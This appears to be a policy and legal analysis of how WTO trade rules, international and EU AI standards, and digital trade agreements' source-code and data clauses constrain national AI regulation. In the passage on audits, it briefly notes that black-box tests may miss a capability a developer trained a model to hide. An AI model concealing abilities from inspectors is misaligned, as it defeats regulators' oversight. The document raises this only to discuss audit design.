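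The openness test is an obstacle for a small founding group that hopes to write AI standards for everyone else. Its standards would not count under Article 2.4 or earn the presumption in Article 2.5, although its members could still bind themselves by treaty and cut off trade with outsiders, as under jurisdictional certification. The two-member council in the MIRI draft would certainly fail the test. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of an AI system many governments have borrowed, probably would too, because countries join it by invitation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is in a stronger position because national standards bodies from any country can join.

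*US–Tuna II* also raises a doubt about *EC–Sardines*. If the six principles now help define an international standard, a government might argue that a standard adopted by a narrow vote fails the consensus principle, and no ruling has settled the point.

### Is AI a product or a service?

The TBT Agreement covers goods but not services. A robot or medical device that contains AI is clearly a product, and the software installed in it is part of that product. A company that runs a model on its own servers abroad and answers customers' questions through a website appears to be supplying a service. A model that customers download and run themselves falls in between, and WTO members have never agreed how to classify it.

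Governments have notified measures on AI and digital services under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), but this is weak evidence that they accept that the agreement applies, because a government may notify a measure out of caution. The EU filed its draft AI Act, which covers AI "embedded or not embedded into physical products", under an information technology code. Kenya filed a code of practice on AI under the customs heading for electrical machinery. According to ÚNMZ's *Nové notifikace* (2025), a bulletin from the Czech standards office, Vietnam notified a draft regulation on digital-signature certification services in October 2025.

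Soprana's thesis on AI governance and trade law concludes that the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers an AI policy to the extent that the policy affects trade in services, and that how strictly it limits the policy depends partly on how AI-powered services are classified. The main duties to open a market and treat foreign suppliers equally apply only in sectors where a government has made commitments. In those sectors, Article VI restricts technical standards and licensing rules that undermine a commitment in ways nobody could reasonably have expected when the government made it. Many commitments on computer services date from the 1990s, when almost nobody expected mandatory safety tests for AI, so a new testing law might well meet that condition. The complainant would also have to show that the rule itself is flawed, for example because its criteria are vague or it is needlessly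 burdensome.

| | Technical regulation on a product | Testing procedure for a product | Technical rule on a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty towards international standards | Use them as a basis (TBT Article 2.4) | Use international guides and recommendations as a basis (TBT Article 5.4) | No duty to use them; a panel takes account of those the country applies (GATS Article VI) |
| Reward for following them | Presumption that the rule is no unnecessary obstacle | No such presumption | Some help in defending the rule |
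| Ground for departing from them | Ineffective or inappropriate for the objective | Inappropriate for the country, for reasons such as safety or national security | None needed |

Even an AI law about goods may fall partly outside the TBT Agreement. Under the Appellate Body's test, a document is a technical regulation only if it applies to an identifiable product, lays down the product's characteristics, and makes compliance mandatory. Rules on production methods count if they relate to those characteristics. In a 2014 dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body required a "sufficient nexus" between method and characteristics but declined to say which methods meet that requirement. In a later dispute over palm oil, a panel accepted that a product's quality can be one of its characteristics.

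That line will be hard to draw for AI laws because so many regulate the developer's conduct. A rule on the accuracy of training data probably has a close enough link to how the finished system behaves, while a rule that protects whistleblowers at an AI company does not. Lawyers could argue either side for requirements on human oversight or risk management.

### What governments have asked about AI laws

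A government must notify other members of a draft regulation that may significantly affect their trade if the draft departs from the relevant international standard or if no such standard exists. It must do so while the text can still be changed, and take their comments into account. If comments do not resolve the issue, another member can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee. Da Fonseca Azevedo estimates that by July 2024 members had notified about 500 measures on digital products, including connected devices, drones and AI, and had raised 51 concerns. That is roughly one concern for every ten notifications, compared with about one in 65 for all products since 1995. The figures are approximate because she sorted the digital measures by hand from a keyword search, but digital rules do seem to draw concerns more often than product rules in general.

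Locks reports a preliminary WTO Secretariat estimate that each cybersecurity concern affected imports worth $159 billion on average. The committee's workload has kept growing. According to Business and Maritime West Africa, in 2025 members submitted a record 5,206 notifications of new or changed measures on all subjects, and the committee held a session on AI and other emerging technologies.

The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. In March 2022 China complained that the definition of an AI system was too broad and asked the EU to drop regulators' power to obtain source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on the OECD's and had to be technology-neutral to last. It said regulators would need source code to check high-risk systems and would have to give reasons before demanding it. From November 2022 China also questioned the conformity assessment procedures and whether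 the penalties were proportionate. The EU answered that providers would follow the assessments already required by other product laws, and that the penalties resembled those in its data protection law.

Both sides gained something from this without a ruling. China put its objections on record while the text was still a draft, and the EU had to explain choices it might otherwise have justified only at home. But the exchange could have gone much deeper. da Fonseca Azevedo found little discussion of technical solutions in the committee's minutes. Members also settle many concerns in private without publishing the outcome, so outsiders cannot tell how often a government has weakened a rule to satisfy a trading partner.

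The EU's stated objectives could matter in a dispute. It listed four: consumer protection and the prevention of deception; human health or safety; quality requirements; and harmonisation. The presumption in Article 2.5 covers only objectives that Article 2.2 names, and only the first two match. Parts of the act that protect fundamental rights, for instance against discrimination by an algorithm, might therefore not receive the presumption even if they followed an ISO standard exactly.

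### A country that wants independent tests

Suppose a country requires every advanced AI system to refuse to help users attack computer networks, and requires an accredited laboratory, independent of the developer, to test for this before release. An ISO standard on the same subject requires only that the developer document its own assessment of the risk. Another government complains that the law keeps its developers out of the market.

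Whether a voluntary standard binds a government may depend on whether the government's law concerns a product. The TBT Agreement covers a law that applies to AI inside factory robots. If the law applies to a model on a foreign server, GATS probably governs, and the ISO standard matters much less. It is unknown which agreement covers a downloadable model, and a panel might apply both to different parts of the same law.

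If the systems are products, the testing duty is most likely a conformity assessment procedure, because the laboratory checks whether a system meets a requirement. Article 5 would then apply instead of Article 2. The ban on helping with attacks could itself be a technical regulation if a panel accepts that refusing a request is a product characteristic, which is plausible but untested. A law that only required developers to have their systems tested and publish the results would be harder to classify, because the test would have no pass mark.

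The ISO standard would probably qualify as international, but its relevance is less clear. A standard about documents arguably has little to do with laboratory tests, although both concern how to show that a system is safe. Article 5.4 also refers to "guides or recommendations" where Article 2.4 refers to standards, so the developer's government would have to persuade the panel that the ISO text is a guide or recommendation.

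Next, the panel would have to decide whether the country had used the standard as a basis for its law, and it could rule either way. If the law requires the ISO documentation and adds a test, the country can argue that it built on the standard, much as *EC–Hormones* allows a measure to adopt some elements of a standard and go further. The other government would answer that the standard's purpose is to let developers assess themselves, and that compulsory outside testing contradicts it, as the European rule contradicted the standard on sardines.

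If the country lost that argument, it could still defend the test by showing why the standard was inappropriate. Article 5.4 includes national security and human safety among its examples of acceptable reasons. A developer has a commercial reason to play down a flaw, and a regulator cannot tell from a document what the developer left out. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach four weeks before the company told Services Australia, though that case involved an internal agent and not a product on sale. The complainant would probably have to prove that documentation was good enough, by analogy with Peru's burden under Article 2.4.

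The test must also be no stricter than necessary to give the country adequate confidence that systems comply. Suppose that reviewing developers' documents catches 60 of every 100 systems that break the rule, and independent testing catches 90. Document review would then be a poor substitute, because it would miss 40 of those systems instead of 10. But if developers could run the same tests themselves while a government official watched, and this also caught 90 at half the cost, requiring an outside laboratory would be much harder to justify. No government has figures like these for AI, so the outcome of a dispute might depend largely on which side had the burden of proof.

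The details of the scheme could sink it more easily than its purpose. The country would have to:

- test foreign systems on terms no worse than those for similar domestic ones, in the same order and with equal protection for trade secrets
- accept results from foreign laboratories whenever possible, provided it was satisfied that their procedures gave equivalent assurance
- limit any new test after an update to what it needed to restore confidence in the system.

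The last duty could be hard to meet, because a small update can change a model's behaviour in ways that only a full test would reveal. A rule that recognised only domestic laboratories would be the easiest part to challenge.

The country would also have to notify other WTO members of its draft law and leave a reasonable interval before the law took effect, unless it faced an urgent problem of safety or national security. WTO members have agreed that for technical regulations the interval should normally be at least six months, which is a long time for a newly discovered danger to stay on the market.

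The country would have a good chance of keeping independent tests for AI inside products if it wrote down what the tests were for, accepted competent foreign laboratories and recorded why developers' own documents had proved inadequate. If it lost, it might still invoke the WTO's general or security exceptions. It could also change the law, offer compensation or accept retaliation, although many disputes now never reach a final ruling because the WTO's appeals system has collapsed.

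### How much freedom is left?

Critics can point out that these rules influence governments long before any dispute. Copying an international standard gives a regulator a presumption of legality, while departing from it means notifying the draft, answering objections and perhaps paying for years of litigation. An official in a small ministry may sensibly conclude that a stricter rule is not worth the trouble. Da Fonseca Azevedo cites a study of standard-setting by Klotz that describes standards as voluntary in law but binding in practice. The number of disputes is consistent with this, since members had sent some 54,600 TBT notifications by 2024 and only 11 disputes had led to rulings. Governments may have had little to argue about, or they may have softened their rules to avoid an argument. The pressure is hard to measure because there is no record of the laws that nobody dared to propose.

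Others welcome the pressure on governments to adopt international standards. The WTO secretariat's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) warns that conflicting national AI rules would particularly harm the trade of small companies, which can least afford several sets of tests. An international standard with a reasonable test would spare them that duplication, and a country without AI specialists could adopt a better rule than it could have written itself.

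Yet the rulings leave governments more freedom than a warning about standards might suggest. The preamble to the TBT Agreement recognises that no country should be prevented from protecting health or safety "at the levels it considers appropriate", provided it does not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. In the cases above, Australia kept its plain packaging, the United States kept a dolphin-safe label, and Europe still bans hormone-treated beef. Only the sardine rule gave way, and it protected European fishing fleets at least as much as shoppers. Governments may also write their own specifications for what they buy, since the TBT Agreement leaves government purchasing to a separate agreement. A country could therefore require independent tests for every AI system that its hospitals or tax office buy, and Article 2.4 would not apply.

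Developing countries have some extra flexibility. Under Article 12.4, other members should not expect them to base their rules on standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. The TBT Committee can also grant them temporary exceptions on request.

These freedoms are more useful to a government that can produce evidence. Australia, the United States and the EU each had scientists, trade lawyers and the means to pursue a case for years. A small country that wanted independent tests would have to build the same kind of case with far fewer people, and the companies it was trying to regulate would hold much of the evidence. It would find it easiest to win the argument while the standard is still a draft, when adding a sentence that allows governments to require outside testing might remove most of the legal risk. The TBT Agreement requires members to play a full part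 in preparing standards, "within the limits of their resources".

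## Who writes AI standards, and which policy choices do they settle?

A government that wants to change a draft AI standard usually has to work through its national standards body. The main international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, many of them private. The private American National Standards Institute (ANSI), for example, votes for the United States and, as ISO records, runs the committee's secretariat.

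### From proposal to ballot

A standard usually starts with a proposal from a national body. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook of both organisations, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the proposal, and at least five must promise experts to work on it. Participating members commit to voting and contributing, while observing members mainly follow the work and comment.

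A working group of experts then writes the text. National bodies nominate the experts, who take part as individuals and do not have to defend a national position. ISO does not pay them, and their employers normally cover their time and travel. Some national bodies also charge a fee for taking part, so a small charity often can't afford to send people to every meeting the way a large company can.

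The committee comments on the draft, and its leaders look for consensus, which here means no sustained opposition from any important interest. All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on a revised draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text changes after this vote, a final eight-week ballot follows. ISO estimates that a standard takes about three years from proposal to publication.

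According to ISO, SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020. If all 47 had voted on a draft, 12 votes against would have stopped it. But members vote after the experts have settled most of the text, so a country that sends no experts can reject a standard more easily than it can shape one.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the company

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures through which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, act on the results, keep records and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation that leaves one out must explain why. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

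Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation writes its own risk criteria. The standard does not specify how accurate a system must be, which tests it must pass or how much risk is acceptable. Two makers of medical software could hold the same certificate even if one accepted ten times as many errors as the other. This flexibility makes the standard useful in very different countries and industries. However, a government that relied on the standard alone would let the companies it was trying to regulate decide how much risk is acceptable.

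### Europe writes its own

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act of 2024 does the same for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Article 10, for example, requires suitable training data, and Article 17 requires a quality management system, but neither specifies exactly what an engineer must do.

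Companies can get that detail from a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but must then prove in another way that it complies with the law.

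A committee called JTC 21 drafts the EU's AI standards. Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in June 2021. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Its officials attend meetings and explain the law but do not draft or vote. A 2022 amendment to EU law reserves the final decisions on such standards for national standards bodies.

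The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, although adopting it would have saved time. It told the European Ombudsman that the standard and the Act have fundamentally different objectives and definitions of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, although Locks notes that the WTO duty to use international standards also covers standards bodies.

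The work went slowly. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on a shortcut, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If national members supported a draft at the enquiry stage, when outsiders can also comment, it would skip the final vote, and any comments would have to wait for the next edition. A flaw identified in those comments might therefore gain legal effect before anyone corrected it.

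CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Adoption came about 38 months after the original request, roughly as long as the EU took to negotiate the whole AI Act. Other standards will take longer. iTeh Standards lists expected publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and May 2027 for the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*).

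If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", which create the same presumption. Representatives of the member states would vote on them, so governments would have more direct influence than they have in JTC 21. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

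EU legislators instead postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its reasons include late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed. If legislators had tied them to the publication of standards, JTC 21 could have delayed the duties again by missing another deadline.

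### What a member state can no longer decide

If a company sells recruitment software and follows EN 18286, every national regulator in the EU will have to presume that its quality management meets Article 17 once the duties start to apply. Spain could not demand a different system, or a Spanish certificate for the same requirement. Spain's standards body must also adopt European standards as national ones without alteration. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), another JTC 21 draft, states this rule at the front.

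Germany thought some European standards for building materials were incomplete, so it required extra national approval for products that already carried the European CE mark. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in *Commission v Germany*, holding that Germany should have used the EU procedure for challenging standards it considered inadequate.

Any member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. A member state can therefore argue that a standard is too weak, but it cannot make the final decision.

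National regulators can still check whether a company follows the standard, and they can rebut the presumption of conformity with evidence. Under Article 82, they can order a company to fix a system that complies with the act but endangers people. Member states may also give workers stronger protection against their employers' use of AI.

Most of the loss of autonomy comes from the AI Act itself, which prevents states from adding most requirements of their own for high-risk systems. Harmonised standards take away some of national regulators' freedom to interpret the act, and can also affect who checks a system. Under Article 43, providers of certain biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they must use an outside assessor. A state that wanted independent checks on those systems could lose them as the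 Commission cites more standards.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the risk that remains after a company has put safeguards in place to be "acceptable". The act doesn't set a numerical limit, and setting one would involve a policy choice.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients need an urgent scan. Of 100,000 patients, 1,000 have a dangerous condition. On the default setting, the system misses 50 of them and sends 5,000 healthy people for scans. A more cautious setting misses only 20 but sends 15,000 healthy people for scans. A standard that allowed the system to miss up to 5% of dangerous cases would permit both settings, while a 2% limit would permit only the cautious one.

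The stricter limit would find 30 more sick patients but lead to 10,000 unnecessary scans, or about 333 for each patient found. Engineers can measure these effects, but they cannot work out from the data whether the extra scans are worthwhile. A country with idle scanners might reasonably accept them. In a country with long queues, the unnecessary scans could delay treatment for other patients and do more harm than the missed cases. A single European limit would settle the question for both countries.

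A standard could let each company set the number, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The company would then make the policy choice, although patients and hospitals would bear most of the consequences. The Commission's criteria for reviewing standards call for more precision, including clear text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. Standards that meet these criteria are easier to enforce, but they take more policy decisions away from governments.

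Even a choice of test method can be political. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke, and requires manufacturers to measure them using ISO methods. The measuring machines leave the filter's tiny ventilation holes open, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips. Dutch health campaigners argued that smokers therefore inhale far more than the legal maximum. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the law but ruled that the EU could not enforce the ISO methods against the general public without publishing them in the Official Journal.

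### The code for general-purpose models

The standards for high-risk systems mostly concern particular uses, such as hiring. The EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which include advanced AI. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months with comments from roughly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

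The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Companies may use it to show how they comply with the AI Act, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that codes of practice create no presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore find that a company has broken the law even if it followed the code. The Commission can also revise the code without going through CEN and CENELEC.

The code treats acceptable risk much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Companies with the most capable models must define levels of risk, say which they consider acceptable and explain why to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can challenge that reasoning, but the company makes the first proposal. Member states have even less influence here than over high-risk systems, because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A government that thought a company had set its limit too high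 could complain to the Commission, but its own regulator could not order a lower one.

### Two countries and two standards

Countries may all want a common standard and still disagree about which one to adopt. Suppose that countries A and B each have their own standard for documenting AI safety. If both use A's, A's companies can sell in both markets without changing anything, which is worth 4 to A. B's companies get the same access but have to rewrite their procedures, so B gets only 2. If both use B's, B gets 4 and A gets 2. If each country keeps its own, companies have to do the paperwork twice, and each country gets 1. If each switches to the other's, companies in both countries have to rewrite their procedures and the standards still don't match, so each country gets 0. A's result comes first in each cell.

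| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Once both countries use A's standard, neither gains by leaving. B would fall from 2 to 1 if it went back to its own. The agreement therefore needs no inspectors or fines, unlike an agreement to run safety tests that each country would rather skip. The difficulty is in choosing the standard, because A gains 3 from sharing its own but only 1 from sharing B's.

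Holding out can leave both countries worse off. Suppose neither country knows what the other will do, and each insists on its own standard 80% of the time. At that rate, the other country does equally well by insisting or giving way. They reach a common standard only 32% of the time, and each averages 1.6, less than the 2 it would get if it accepted the other's standard from the start.

This rewards whoever moves first. If A's companies have already built their procedures around A's standard and clearly will not change, B does better by adopting it too. But if A's standard would leave B worse off by more than 1, through extra expense or lost protection, B will prefer to keep its own. The EU made a similar judgement about ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that sell both in Europe and elsewhere may now have to maintain two overlapping sets of procedures. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025)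 warned of this in a draft paper on AI standards.

### Who gets the standard they want?

*Setting International Standards* (2003) and *The New Global Rulers* (2011), both by the political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe, found that countries had the most influence over international standards when their domestic system fitted the way ISO and the IEC work, with one national body that gathers information early and presents a single position. Economic size and technical skill were not enough. The 2011 book drew on a survey of American and European companies. Many European countries have such a system, but the United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American companies often heard about international proposals too late to influence them.

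AI may turn out differently, because the leading developers are American and ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat. China has also been active from the start, and hosted the committee's first meeting in Beijing in 2018. But each country has only one vote. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 plenary, ten of them from the EU. If those ten voted together against a proposal, the other 15 could not give it a two-thirds majority.

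Developing countries have much less influence. The same list included only two African members, Nigeria and South Africa, and one Latin American member, Brazil, with Peru as an observer. A country can choose to join, but it needs specialists who can follow several drafts for years and funding to pay them.

Company participation is harder to measure. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ because some consultants described themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot check this because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

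Public money narrows the gap a little. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in all standards work, including AI. Some have influence. The small-business group leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management standards, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. However, the Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

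### Private drafting and public law

The EU's courts have gradually come to treat harmonised standards more like law. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a Dublin youth centre whose floors cracked because the crushed stone beneath them contained pyrite. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, and that the Commission must monitor the drafting closely.

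Critics object to making people pay to read the law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups wanted free access to four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, which should now include EN 18286. Even so, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers that standard only for purchase, so anyone who wants a free copy may have to request it from the Commission.

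Drafts remain confidential, apart from the version released for public comment. CEN and CENELEC restrict access to working documents, and their code of conduct generally forbids participants from revealing who said what in a meeting. The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas because they have no legal effect. This reading of the judgment is reasonable, but it denies the public the information when it would be most useful, before the committee has settled the text. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

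Defenders of private drafting reply that few officials know enough about AI to write technical requirements, and that companies will have to use the result. This is a good reason to involve engineers, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs them. The ICC's draft paper offers another argument, suggesting that even slow standards can respond faster than regulation. JTC 21's slow work is evidence against this, though revising a standard may still be quicker than amending an EU law.

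A standard gains legal force only when a public authority chooses to use it. A government outside the EU can cite ISO/IEC 42001 in its law, adopt parts of it, or write stricter rules and defend them if a trading partner complains. Inside the EU, the Commission makes that choice for all 27 member states, and a government that disagrees can only object. A small country outside the EU can ignore EN 18286, but its companies may still follow the standard to sell in Europe, even though they had no vote on what it requires.

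## What limits do digital trade agreements already put on AI regulation?

Many governments limited their power to regulate AI before they had any AI law. Since the mid-2010s, trade agreements have included chapters on software, data and online services, and some clauses in these chapters restrict what regulators may demand from foreign developers. Negotiators wrote the most important of these clauses before ChatGPT existed, largely to stop governments from making foreign companies hand over their technology.

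### Two clauses on source code

Software companies closely guard their source code, the text programmers write to create a program, because a competitor who obtains it can copy the product. Two large trade agreements protect source code. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) took effect in 2018, and its members include Japan, Australia, Canada and, more recently, the United Kingdom. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada) took effect in 2020.

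Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, forbids governments to require "transfer of, or access to, source code" before a foreign company's software can be imported, distributed, sold or used. The article comes from the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, and Intellectual Property Watch (2015) printed the same wording before the United States left that agreement. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, protects more software but gives regulators an exception.

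| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Software it protects | Mass-market software, except software for critical infrastructure | All software |
| Algorithms | Not mentioned | Protected if "expressed in that source code" |
| What a regulator may still demand | Changes to the code that make it comply with the law | The code itself, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |
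| Condition | The law must be consistent with the agreement | Safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |

Under the CPTPP, a regulator may order a developer to fix its code but may not require access to the code as a condition of sale.

Both clauses protect only companies from other member countries. The United States does not belong to the CPTPP, and its older trade agreement with Australia has no source-code clause. Australia could therefore demand OpenAI's source code without breaking either clause, unless the software belonged to a subsidiary in a CPTPP country such as Japan. Canada has less freedom because it belongs to both of the agreements that contain these clauses.

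### A law on model weights

Suppose Canada required every developer to give a public AI safety institute access to a model's weights before release. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Canada has no such law, and its last general AI bill lapsed in January 2025.

It is unclear whether a file of weights is source code. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", but does not define source code. In ordinary usage, source code is code that people write and read, whereas training produces weights automatically and nobody can read them like a program. *AI Model Registries* (2024) lists weights and source code as components that a developer can release separately. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama 3 model but not the training code. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*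 (2025) compares weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. That comparison concerns free speech in US law, so it would carry little authority in a trade dispute.

A panel would probably find that weights are not source code, because treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. The US government could argue that the clause exists to protect trade secrets, and that weights are often an AI company's most valuable secret. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, asked in its submission on the USMCA (CCIA (2025)) for a new promise not to require disclosure of weights as a condition of marketing AI, which suggests it is not sure that Article 19.16 already covers them.

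Winning that argument might not be enough for Canada. To run the weights, the institute would also need software that describes the model's structure, and the article clearly covers that software's source code. The developer could avoid the problem by supplying a finished program, but some tests might require changes to the code.

Canada would then have to rely on the USMCA's exception. It could argue that testing a particular model before release is an "inspection" or "examination", neither of which requires suspicion of wrongdoing. The United States could answer that the word "specific" rules out a demand that applies to every product, since otherwise the exception would cancel the rule. Both readings are plausible. Canada's position would be stronger if an official chose individual models to examine and recorded the reasons, rather than collecting code from everyone.

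The exception also requires the code to go to a "regulatory body", so a research institute that only advises the government may not qualify. Canada could give a regulator the power to obtain the code and let the institute's staff work for that regulator.

A Japanese developer would rely on the CPTPP, which has no comparable exception for regulators. Canada would have to argue that weights are not source code or that the model is not mass-market software. A chatbot with millions of users probably counts as mass-market software, while a model built for one bank probably doesn't. *Chapitre 14*, the agreement's French text from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, also makes the source-code duty subject to exceptions and reservations in other chapters. A government might escape the duty if it had reserved the right to regulate the relevant sector when it joined.

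Canada would decide first whether its law complied. If the US government disagreed, it could ask for a panel under the USMCA, but the developer could not. A panel could not strike down the law, but if Canada lost and kept the law, the United States could suspend trade benefits of equivalent value. Canada might also invoke national security, since both agreements allow a member to take measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. That wording leaves much of the judgement to the member. The defence would be much stronger for a test of whether a model can help design weapons than for a test for bias in recruitment.

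### Do the clauses block audits?

Critics think regulators will usually get access too late. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, argues in Policy Options (2026) that the USMCA exception applies only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. He wants labour and consumer regulators to be able to regularly examine software that sets wages or schedules. *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), by the US consumer group Public Citizen, adds that regulators may need to see the code to find grounds for an investigation.

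These objections rest on a narrower reading of the exception than its wording requires, because inspections and examinations often take place before anything has gone wrong. But no panel has ruled on this, and a cautious ministry may not want to be the first to test it. Public Citizen's concern about independent auditors is harder to answer, because the exception allows a regulator to receive code but gives universities and private laboratories no such right. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) argues that some conformity and audit checks need source code, and recommends revising the clauses.

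Many useful audits don't need access to source code. To check whether recruitment software discriminates against women, a regulator could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. The Article 19.16 restriction would not apply, because the regulator would see only the software's answers. This method is less likely to find a fault that appears only after a rare input, or an ability that the developer has trained the model to hide. Inspectors looking for those may need the weights or the code, so the clauses matter most for safety tests that examine a model's internals.

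Defenders reply that governments have used approval procedures to obtain foreign technology, and that a company cannot recover a secret once a competitor has it. Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* describes the ban on forced transfers as part of a cornerstone of US economic and national security strategy. CCIA argues that the rules have proved durable and flexible, and that there is no credible evidence they would constrain reasonable US laws. That claim is less relevant to Canada and Mexico, whose laws American companies are more likely to complain about.

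The security concern is stronger for weights than for ordinary code, because a thief could run the stolen model immediately. If ten governments each demanded a copy, and each copy independently had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Governments could avoid most of this added risk by inspecting models on the developer's computers. The source-code clauses would still apply to any code governments saw there, because the clauses restrict access as well as transfer.

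Some newer agreements give regulators more room. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* quotes a bilateral source-code article with exceptions for certification procedures, competition authorities and regulators that protect people online. Under that wording, a government could require an examination before sale as part of certification, without arguing about what "specific" means. The EU's AI Act lets regulators obtain the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to check compliance and have found testing and documents insufficient. A Canadian law with the same conditions would be easier to defend under the USMCA than one that demanded code from every developer at the outset.

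### Data and the location of computers

Article 19.11 of the USMCA forbids members from restricting cross-border transfers of information that a business needs, unless the restriction is necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective. The CPTPP has a similar exception, provided the measure does not discriminate arbitrarily, disguise a trade restriction or limit transfers more than the objective requires.

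A law that kept patients' medical records in the country would prevent foreign developers from copying them abroad to train models. The government could defend it on privacy grounds, but would have to explain why removing names or requiring a secure foreign server would not protect patients well enough. Trade rules can also bind regional governments that took no part in the negotiations. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* warns that Montana and California laws on exports of sensitive personal data could face a challenge.

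The same clause might affect limits on exporting AI. Model weights are information, so a ban on sending them to another member country could count as restricting a data transfer. Under jurisdictional certification, a government that stopped exporting models to an uncertified country would probably need to invoke the security exception if both countries belonged to the same digital trade agreement.

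Limits on server-location requirements are stricter. Under Article 19.12 of the USMCA, a government may not require a company to use or locate servers in its territory as a condition of doing business there. The equivalent CPTPP rule has an exception for legitimate public policy objectives, but Article 19.12 contains no exceptions. A government that wanted to require frontier models to be kept on domestic servers, where its inspectors could reach them, would have to rely on the USMCA's general or security exceptions.

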